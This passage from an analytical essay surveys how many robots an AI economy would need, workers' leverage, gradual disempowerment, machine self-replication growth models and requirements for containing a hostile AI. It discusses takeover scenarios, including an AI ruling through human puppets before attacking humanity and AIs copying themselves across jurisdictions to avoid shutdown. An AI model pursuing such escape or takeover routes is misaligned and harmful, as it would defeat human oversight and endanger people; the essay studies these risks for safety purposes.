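Cotra explained that her figure had left out the robots. She has in mind millions of robots and perhaps only thousands of people, who would do the remaining jobs, like the workers who pick things up and put them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee still thinks thousands is too low, more because of the number of sites than the amount of work. If 100,000 mines, substations and cable routes each needed one person present at all hours, and covering the shifts took four or five people per site, the total would be 400,000 to 500,000, even if each person did only a few minutes' work a day. Thousands would be enough only if nearly all the sites ran with nobody there.

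Collier raised the related difficulty that the chips and energy AI uses are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, and that many suppliers of obscure components have little reason to automate for AI's sake. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will take over many physical tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. Her answer depends on her view of brains and bodies, because a general model cannot do general work with a body that keeps breaking.

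Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would like a graph of how robot hands are improving, and wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million or whether engineers don't know how. If robot control software stagnated, she would predict later dates. Lee is watching the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He would conclude that he was wrong if their numbers rose rapidly, even if the robots weren't very good.

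Lee and Cotra differ over specialised machines. If robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would take any automation that does more of the work of producing AI as a sign that people are becoming less essential.

She would also like someone to map in detail which steps of that work people do, which machines do, and how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. Almost no such studies exist. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineering work that assumes abundant AI labour, and names only one public example, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build. Until there are more, Cotra's figure of thousands and Lee's of tens of millions are both informed guesses.

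### Whether an AI could start small

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues on strategic grounds that an AI that wanted a world without people would need a very large number of machines. He sets aside microscopic self-copying machines and vastly superhuman intelligence, because many people find both improbable.

An AI that relied on ordinary robots and factories would be vulnerable while building them, because people could see them and attack before they were finished. It would also need constant electricity, which people can live without, and it would run in a few data centres that people could bomb or disconnect. Turchin therefore imagines that the AI first gains power in one country and rules through human puppets. Its robots then spend about a year building more robots before it attacks the rest of humanity.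 Chip factories would be the main difficulty, and some of the robots would probably be humanoid so that they could operate machinery designed for people.

Turchin thinks this infrastructure would have to be comparable in size to the whole world economy, and admits it could be difficult to hide. He doesn't derive the figure, and it may be too high, since much of the world economy exists to feed, house and entertain people. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of American GDP. An AI economy could surely drop some of that spending, but not all of it, because the same mines, ports and power stations serve both households and chip factories. However, Turchin's AI also has to win a war, which could increase the infrastructure it needs.

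Some readers who replied to him assumed instead that a virus had already killed nearly everyone. One suggested that a clever AI might then need only one robot, a roomful of equipment and some rooftop solar panels. The robot would build a crude second one from car parts, and the number of robots would keep doubling. Others objected that the robot and the panels would wear out long before the AI could make new chips, and that robots made from scrap would be worse than the robots that made them. If each generation kept 90 per cent of the precision of the one before, ten doublings would produce about a thousand robots, but the newest would have only 35 per cent of the original's precision.

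Defenders of the small start answered that rooftop solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and that modern supply chains are complicated because people want large-scale production at the lowest cost. An AI could make chips with electron beams instead of the light-based machines that factories use now. This would be far slower and more expensive, but the technology is probably simpler.

*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND's study of extinction, argues that an AI could take as long as it liked over its plans once people had permanently lost control. It would still have to keep its existing chips working in the meantime.

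The choice between a small start and a large one depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to control each robot. Until the AI can make chips, it has only the ones people left behind. Suppose it salvages ten million advanced chips. If each robot needs 10,000 of them, the AI can run 1,000 robots, which have to revive the chip industry before the salvaged chips fail. If each robot needs one chip, the AI can run ten million robots, which is in the range Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would require. One of the readers thought the chips in a driverless car would be about enough for a robot, in which case abandoned cars could supply its computer as well as many of its parts.

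The lower figure seems more plausible for movement alone, since driverless cars already steer themselves with the computers they carry. Working out how to rebuild a chip factory may take far more computing power, but one planner can serve a whole fleet, so the computing power for planning need not rise with every robot added. Even if controlling the robots took little computing power, the AI would still face Lee's problems of poor hands and missing know-how.

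A start this small is also possible only if nobody interferes. Hostile people can find one robot on a rooftop and switch it off, so we can't infer how many machines an AI would need to defeat humanity from how many it would need to survive afterward.

### How the balance shifts as machines take over the work

In the first stage, AI would probably direct human workers, as Forethought predicts. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes superintelligent AIs coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Lee thinks a whole society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people would refuse.

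In this stage, workers as a group keep all their leverage because all physical work stops if they stop, but individual workers lose much of theirs. An electrician who is one of a few people able to repair a transformer can bargain or refuse. If an AI can talk anyone through the repair, it can ask someone else.

As robots take over more tasks, the ones left to people become fewer and more critical. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. A complete walkout would then stop an economy 20 times as large, but a partial strike would achieve less than it does now, since so many other people could do the strikers' work.

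Pay may follow a similar course. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. Binder likewise expects that a rush to build robots and automated factories could at first draw more people into factory work. Workers might therefore feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power. They would keep that power longest where a job needs a rare skill that AIs have not learned, or where the site is so remote that a replacement would take weeks to arrive.

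In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures progress towards full automation by how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it were removed. Every major sector today would lose 100 per cent, because machines such as tractors and looms need operators. In her terms, a sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can first produce anything on their own, *parity* when removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. She applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power stations and everything else that AIs run on.

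Barely adequate production would not meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year and the machines could replace only a fiftieth, they would be producing something, but their equipment would gradually run out. Even so, people would already have lost the ability to stop production at once by walking out. Cotra points out that nobody may notice when AI research becomes adequate, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely manage it. The same is likely to be true of mines and power stations, whose owners won't send all their staff home to test whether the machines can run them alone.

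Cotra expects that once AIs reach supremacy in production, every country will depend wholly on automated armed forces, and thinks AIs could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. People's labour would no longer give them any leverage, so any control they still had would have to come from elsewhere, such as a way to switch the machines off or the AIs' willingness to obey.

### States that do not need their people

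Long before that point, automation could change how governments treat their citizens, whether or not any AI disobeyed. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people and often do, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". A country with few people but an automated industrial base could also have far more firepower than a populous country without one.

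*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same shift at the level of countries. Wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but AI in effect turns capital into labour, so a state's power would come to depend on how capable its AIs are and how many chips it has to run them.

The historical support for the argument is fairly strong. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed educated workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. That pressure is weaker in states that live on oil and similar income, where rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

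Oil does not determine a country's politics by itself, though. Norway has stayed democratic, perhaps because it had firm democratic institutions before it found oil. Even the most autocratic oil state needs people to guard its rulers and run its wells. A fully automated state would not, so its government might be able to become more autocratic than any oil state's.

Robotics greatly affects how much a government needs people. AI that did only office work could do the job of tax inspectors and replace much of the income they tax, but the government would still need people to build roads and serve as soldiers. Automated forces would replace soldiers who might refuse an order. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, the government would then also have less reason to avoid harming the part of the population its soldiers come from, and could more easily stop protests before they had any effect.

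### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues use *gradual disempowerment* to mean a loss of human influence that happens without any AI seizing power. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind one that has replaced them. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. People might stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. At the extreme, AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

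Governments could tax the machines and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls this kind of proposal a shell game. People worried about the economy hear that the state will fix it, and people worried about the state hear that voters or culture will, but all of these come to need people less at the same time.

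Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is unconvinced that everyone would lose out. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned income, governments could tax more than half of it. He agrees that most people could lose power to a small number of owners, executives and officials. But he doesn't see how those few would lose it too, unless their AIs were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what their owners wanted. The leaders would be few enough to negotiate with each other, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. He guesses that every human losing power despite properly aligned AIs is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

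Davidson's argument depends on property rights, which someone has to enforce. People who have only investments may be left with nothing if they lose them, because they have no wages to fall back on. If machines do the policing, whoever commands them decides whether anyone's investments are safe. His argument is therefore more reassuring about whether some human control survives than about how most people would fare.

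Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. That is true of problems people can see, but in this case people would also be losing some of their means of responding. A general strike, for example, would lose most of its force once machines no longer needed people.

All of this assumes that automation keeps advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption of such accounts. If progress stalled while people still did one essential task in 20, they would keep their leverage over the other 19 until it resumed.

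## Models of how fast machines could build more machines

People's labour gives them leverage, and how long that leverage lasts depends partly on how quickly machines could multiply once they no longer needed human workers. Engineers have studied this by designing factories that copy themselves and asking which parts those factories couldn't make. Economists and AI researchers have used prices and production statistics to estimate how long today's factories take to produce new equipment worth as much as the factories themselves.

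### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, but a plan inside the machine would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one set of instructions in two ways. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever the instructions describe, a copier that duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, and a controller that runs each in turn. The constructor builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the instructions, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Living cells use DNA similarly, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

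Von Neumann first imagined a physical robot that built a copy of itself from finished parts lying around it. *Are self replicating machines feasible* recounts that this "kinematic" model gave way to cellular automata, which are patterns on a grid that change by fixed rules, and that engineers revived it only later. Because the robot started with finished parts, von Neumann had shown that a machine could copy itself in principle, but not that it could make its own motors and switches out of rock.

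In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a study group to the University of Santa Clara in California. The group's results, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), include a design for a factory on the Moon that would build more factories from lunar soil. The first factory would weigh 100 tons, and the design aimed for it to copy itself once a year. If every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years. People on Earth could still control the factory remotely and reprogram it to make other things, according to NASA's summary of the chapter on the factory, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982).

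Robots would strip-mine the soil and carry it to hoppers. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and the robots would put the waste back in the pit. Other machines would turn the materials into parts and assemble them. The appendix on the chemical plant, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, argues that the factory could produce every substance it needed, a property the designers called materials closure.

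Closure of parts is harder to establish. A factory may have all the right metals and still be unable to make a bearing that is round enough. To prove that the seed could make all its own parts, the engineers would have needed a list of every screw, washer, spring and circuit, and a way to make enough of each. They argued that full closure was plausible but did not complete the list, so the design has no exact figure for the parts the seed could not make. The most likely imports are light items that are hard to manufacture, such as microchips, precision instruments and ball bearings. Engineers call these "vitamin parts" because a machine needs them in small amounts and cannot make them itself.

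A small gap in closure becomes a large supply problem as the factories multiply. Suppose the lunar factory could make 95 per cent of its own mass. The first copy would need 5 tons of parts from Earth. In the tenth year, 512 factories would each build a copy, and together the copies would need 2,560 tons of parts. Deliveries from Earth would have to double every year.

Other engineers at the time thought a seed could be smaller and faster. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a 37-ton lunar installation in which a six-ton chemical plant would feed a machine shop that copied the main units in 90 days. In that time the plant would produce only about 23 tons of aluminium, iron and silicon, which suggests that the machine shop would not copy the whole installation. Another NASA paper from 1980, *Self-replicating systems*, proposed a 20-year programme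 of development and demonstration. Nobody has built any of these factories, so their doubling times are design targets rather than measurements.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) avoids the problem of a small seed by starting from the existing economy. Its self-copying machine is a whole network of factories, some of which make parts for the machines that others use. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than usual.

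Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold while AI directs human workers, before robots take over the work. They multiply three gains. Workers would become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation would triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the mean. The number of manual workers would double as people moved out of office jobs that AI had taken over. Together these gains give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to ten.

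This probably counts some gains twice, since a top firm is productive partly because it employs good workers. Damon Binder, whose own model appears below, is also less optimistic about the second gain. In the third part of his series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. If better organisation raised output by a fifth instead of tripling it, the total gain would be a little under fivefold. Even that would require nearly five times as much steel and electricity unless the factories also wasted less.

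For the next stage, in which robots replace the workers, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. They assume that physical technology is no better than today's and that cheap AI can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

One method asks how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so

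5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years.

(The note prints these sums in billions, and its summary table inverts the fractions for both methods.) Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the estimated doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the total cost. But automated factories could run day and night, which they think would more than offset the cost of labour, and better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that doubling would take roughly a year or less.

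The basic figure of 2.1 years assumes that capital doubles in the time it takes to pay for itself. If new equipment started producing as soon as it was finished, growth would compound and the doubling time would fall to 1.4 years. But some output has to replace equipment that wears out. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. These two corrections nearly cancel, so the factor of two to four for better management matters much more, but it has the least evidence behind it.

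The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot does six times as much, because it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000,

100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years,

or about five months. They regard this as far too simple. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owners expect to use it for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too, and each would have only a year to pay for itself. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to one or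 two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight than the other.

The note gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year in its main text, but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was high, which makes an initial doubling time of two years easier to believe than one year.

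Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. From the history of other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so the doubling time must eventually stop falling. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a minimum of days or weeks, based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. But the comparison is imperfect, because rats find their food ready-made, as von Neumann's robot found its parts, while real robots need chips made in factories.

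### Binder's growth model

A car factory cannot copy itself, however profitable it is, because it also needs steel mills, power stations, mines and the firms that build factories. Binder takes the links between industries from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out his full calculation, which uses 2017 data on 398 industries.

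The model divides everything an industry produces between three uses. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment and buildings. At first people consume nothing. If every industry grows at the same rate, then

(I − A − D)x = gKx.

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a list of the yearly output of each industry, in dollars.
- A is a table of materials and services. The entry for steel and cars is the value of steel that goes into each dollar's worth of cars.
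- D is a table of replacements. It gives the value of each kind of equipment or building that an industry must replace each year, per dollar of its output.
- K is a table of capital. It gives the value of each kind of equipment or building that an industry must have in order to produce a dollar of output a year.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so that (I − A − D)x means output minus materials minus replacements.
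- g is the yearly growth rate.

The left side is what remains after production has used up its materials and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Kx = (1/g)x.

Multiplying most lists x by the matrix on the left changes the proportions between industries. A list whose proportions stay the same is an eigenvector, and the number that scales it is its eigenvalue, which here is 1/g. Only the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector in which every industry produces a positive amount, so g is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvector is the mix of industries that can grow fastest.

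The method combines two older ones. Watkins's *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis* gives the standard equations for an economy whose industries need capital to grow, using B for the table Binder calls K. Von Neumann supplied the idea of a maximum growth rate, in work separate from his self-copying machine. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes his version, which lists the goods each activity consumes and produces.

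With a single industry, the tables become ordinary numbers. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses $0.50 of materials and $0.10 of replacements, and requires $1.20 of capital. Then $0.40 is left to invest, and

g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 1.2 = 0.33 a year.

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by g, which gives 2.1 years. Running the same equipment twice as many hours would cut the capital needed per dollar of output to $0.60. It would also cut replacements to $0.05 if wear depended on age rather than use. The growth rate would then rise to 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and the doubling time would fall to 11 months. Working hours matter this much in Binder's results too, because most factories are idle for part of the week.

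The table gives the doubling times, in years, that follow from his growth rates. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock work with pauses for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
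| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. He gets similar results from other rich countries' tables, with an average doubling time of 1.3 years at today's working hours if labour is free.

### Robots, mines and building sites

Robots add little to the doubling time in this model because Binder assumes that each $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time employees. He takes the computing power needed to replace a person's thinking from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would plausibly match a human brain. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude.

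If bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time for round-the-clock work rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. In a later essay Binder writes that a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly. That is hard to reconcile with his own table, in which growth slows by more than 40 per cent, though it remains very fast by today's standards. A tenfold rise may also be smaller than the top of Carlsmith's range implies. Lee's worry about breakdowns applies to the model too, since a robot that wore out before earning back its price could not pay for its replacement.

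Metals would hardly slow growth. As mines use up the best ore, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, so they need more equipment. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings of the economy, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Mining is a small part of the economy, and manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful.

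Energy is a more serious limit. Building four times today's capital would use most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace that oil would be disastrous for the climate. The doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 1.4 with nuclear power. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic for current panels and batteries.

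Binder looks for a way round this in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Today's large solar plants take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, counting everything their suppliers use. He designs much thinner panels that last about a year instead of 25, because durability is mostly wasted in an economy that doubles every few months. With these panels, energy production could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The analysis also covers only energy, and Binder says chips, robots and vehicles have longer supply chains that he can't analyse in the same way.

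Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. A factory that could produce its own value in new equipment in a year would grow at a rate of 1 a year if that equipment started work immediately. If the equipment starts work half a year after someone pays for it, the growth rate g has to satisfy g = e^(−0.5g), which gives 0.70 a year. If an AI's designs made the factory ten times as productive but the delay stayed the same, the growth rate would rise only to 2.65, less than four times as high.

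For his main results, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for other equipment. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders buy some of the materials near the end. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one or two years. With a delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would still double in about 1.5 years, before counting consumption or costlier mining.

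Consumption could slow growth more than limits on mining or construction, because an economy that spent most of its output on things like houses and holidays would have little left for new factories. Binder thinks rivalry would keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. This argument applies to countries competing for power, or to AIs with no interest in consumption. A society that was content and at peace might grow much more slowly.

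Binder also considers faster ways of producing things. Offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments would be unnecessary without human workers, and cheap machines with short lives would often be better than durable ones. Some old methods would become attractive again, because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, which has more than halved the model's maximum growth rate since 1947. Using the best methods from each period, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, with no new technology beyond what full automation requires.

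### Reorganising today's economy

All these growth rates are for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output today but would make up about 17 per cent in that mix. Construction would rise from about 5 to 20 per cent, and metal production from under 1 to nearly 7.

Binder modelled the change with the tables condensed to 71 industries, assuming that living standards must not fall. Machinery and metals could double within months, because so little of today's output goes into them. Electricity would take about four years to double and about two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. The number of robots would reach tens of millions within a few years, which Binder finds broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimates of what factories could produce.

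The size of the first investment has a limited effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investors put part of national income into a separate group of automated factories that reinvest everything they make. Total output doubles after about five years if they invest 13 per cent a year, and after about twelve if they invest 0.1 per cent. A 130-fold cut in investment adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from the factories reinvesting their own output. The same would apply to a seed that an AI built in secret, provided it had complete closure and nobody found it during the extra years.

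### What the models assume

Binder's model assumes that any industry can double if its suppliers do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises earlier forecasts, including one by Davidson, for relying on a theory of growth with a similar property. In the simplest version of that theory, doubling capital always doubles output. The essay still predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than those forecasts do.

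Part of this objection is that inputs complement one another, so the scarcest one holds back the rest. Binder's model allows for that, because each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions and extra steel can't make up for missing electricity. But it can only represent shortages that are visible in its 398 categories. Suppose a special component accounts for 1 per cent of an industry's output, and its makers can double production only every four years. The tables would average it with the other 99 per cent, and the industry would seem able to grow as fast as any other. If every machine needed the component, the whole economy would eventually slow to a doubling every four years.

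Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. When readers raised them, Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build many more of them to make up for long delays. He accepted that one of his larger categories could hide a bottleneck. More spending on chip factories would help with a shortage of buildings and ordinary equipment, but it would help less if, as Lee expects, a few suppliers had to pass on skills that take years to learn.

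Tasks that are hard to automate are another kind of missing input. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings, before labour ran short. If people had to do one task in five, production could double only 2.3 times. Both figures assume that anyone freed from other work can do the remaining tasks. A cashier could soon learn to load boxes for a robot, but could not quickly replace an engineer who adjusts machines in a chip factory. If the engineer's job were the one that was hard to automate, growth could stall well before production had increased twentyfold.

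Binder's largest assumption is that full automation has already happened. He acknowledges this and says that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the model in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the input-output tables show how much steel and machinery a factory needs but not whether a robot can repair the machinery.

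### From doubling times to dates

Once the number of machines is doubling regularly, a simple formula gives the time to any threshold:

t = T × log₂(N\*/N₀).

N₀ is the number of machines at the start, N\* is the number at the threshold, T is the doubling time of the stock, and t is the time it takes to reach the threshold. The logarithm is the number of doublings required.

If there are 16,000 suitable machines at the start, reaching a threshold of 10 million requires 625-fold growth, or 9.3 doublings. Reaching a threshold of 1 billion requires 15.9 doublings. Two people who disagree a hundredfold about the threshold would therefore disagree about the date by only 6.6 doubling times.

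| Doubling time | Years to 10 million | Years to 1 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 9.3 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 18.6 | 31.9 | 13.3 |
| 6 years | 55.7 | 95.6 | 39.9 |

The six-year row uses the rate at which the number of robots in the world last doubled. The date changes much more between that row and the one-year row than between the two thresholds in the one-year row, so better evidence about doubling times would narrow down the date more than a more precise threshold would. An error in the starting number matters even less. If there were really 160,000 suitable machines, the date would come 3.3 doublings sooner.

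If growth speeds up, the exact threshold matters even less. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, but never falls below three months. The number of machines would reach 10 million after about 5.3 years and 1 billion after about 7, so the hundredfold disagreement over the threshold would change the date by less than two years.

The formula does not give the date when doubling begins. The number of robots can already double while people build and repair them, but the threshold for self-sufficiency also depends on closure. Binder says nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. With a doubling time of one year, the hundredfold disagreement about how many machines would be needed amounts to just under seven years, about a third of that 20-year range.

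## Arguments about what technology a society needs to contain an AI

The growth models leave out human interference. People who saw an AI's machines multiplying would probably try to stop them, and their chances of success would depend on the technology they had.

Technology helps both the people trying to contain an AI and the AI itself. It lets people monitor data centres, separate one network from another and use AI to look for attacks. It also gives an AI more machines to take over, and leaves people with more services that they can't safely switch off. Connecting thermostats to a network, for example, can save energy, but it also makes it possible to hijack them remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that someone who did this could burn out the grid's transformers, which can take years to replace.

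Secure hardware also has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where advanced AI chips are by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and adding features that report a chip's location. This would help to find an AI running on smuggled chips, but it would help less to expose one that misbehaved in its maker's own data centre, because those chips would be where they should be.

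### What control consists of

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes people who write about losing control of AI for seldom defining control. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not bound to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. On this definition, people could stay in control without commanding every AI, as long as they could still reliably achieve their goals.

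Control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, which the cybernetics literature calls *requisite variety*. The people and machines they rely on must have goals compatible with their own.

A thermostat follows the loop when it measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Any of these steps can fail. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. People with too many urgent choices may make none. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise knew they were under attack but couldn't agree on a response. An intervention can also work as designed but be in the wrong place. The German army avoided the Maginot Line by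 going through Belgium.

Even a feedback loop with no faults fails if it is too weak or too slow. A heater may not be powerful enough for a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless. Efforts to contain an AI can fail in the same way. If the number of compromised machines doubled every hour, a committee that met once a day would face 24 doublings between meetings, a nearly 17-million-fold increase if there were enough machines to compromise.

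Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If a heater's owner never runs it at full power, its unused capacity doesn't help in a blizzard. Similarly, a government might have a switch that could stop an AI but no official with the authority or the nerve to use it.

On this account, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. An AI that wrecked a country's payment system and then stopped working would control nothing, but people still couldn't pay for food. Courts could likewise lose the ability to judge cases if AI produced fake evidence faster than they could check it.

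People can also lose control of one thing without losing control of everything, so containment can tolerate some failures if people have prepared for them. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, the passengers would probably have survived with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

Some social theorists doubt that this kind of control exists. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a political system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who can reliably get the result they want by disturbing a system does control it, though imperfectly. Without this concept of control, it would be hard to distinguish people who can steer events from people who can't. The doubt is more serious for economies and public opinion than for a data centre, which stops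 when it loses power.

A bigger weakness is that the definition is so broad. It covers both a war that nobody can stop and an airline chatbot that promised a passenger a discount against company policy. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control in this sense. The definition is therefore better for finding weak points than for judging how dangerous a particular AI is.

### Three societies and four tests

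To contain an AI, people have to detect it, isolate it, switch it off and do without it. In the control loop, detection is sensing, while isolation and shutdown are interventions. People have to be able to do without the AI so that losing one system doesn't also cut off food, heat or transport.

The hypothetical comparison below puts the same capable, hostile AI into three societies. The first has computers but few networks, roughly like a rich country in 1975, although no computer of that time could have run such an AI. The second resembles today's rich countries. In the third, robots do nearly all the farming, transport and repair work.

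| Test | Few networks | Like today's | Robotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hard: few people can check what a computer is doing | Mixed: plenty of records, but too many to read | Mixed: sensors everywhere, but AI interprets most of them |
| Isolate | Easy: most computers are already separate | Hard: copies may be running in several countries | Very hard: copies may also be running inside robots |
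| Switch off | Easy: staff can turn off one machine | Possible, but it disrupts banks, hospitals and shops | Possible, but it stops food deliveries and repairs |
| Do without | Easy: clerks still know how to work on paper | Painful: people still do most of the physical work | Impossible without reserves and trained crews |

The society with few networks would be bad at detecting a misbehaving AI. An AI that quietly falsified accounts or engineering calculations might go unnoticed for years, because nobody would have good tools for examining it. It could also persuade its operators to help, since they would still interact with it even if its computer were isolated from others. But there would be hardly any machines for it to take over, and once people became suspicious, they could turn off the computer and go back to paper.

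A society like today's is most likely to fail at isolating an AI. It has far better tools for noticing an attack, but the AI could copy itself to rented servers in countries whose governments disagree about what to do. Shutting down enough of those servers would be expensive. People could still grow food, drive lorries and operate much of their equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 to restore power after a cyberattack.

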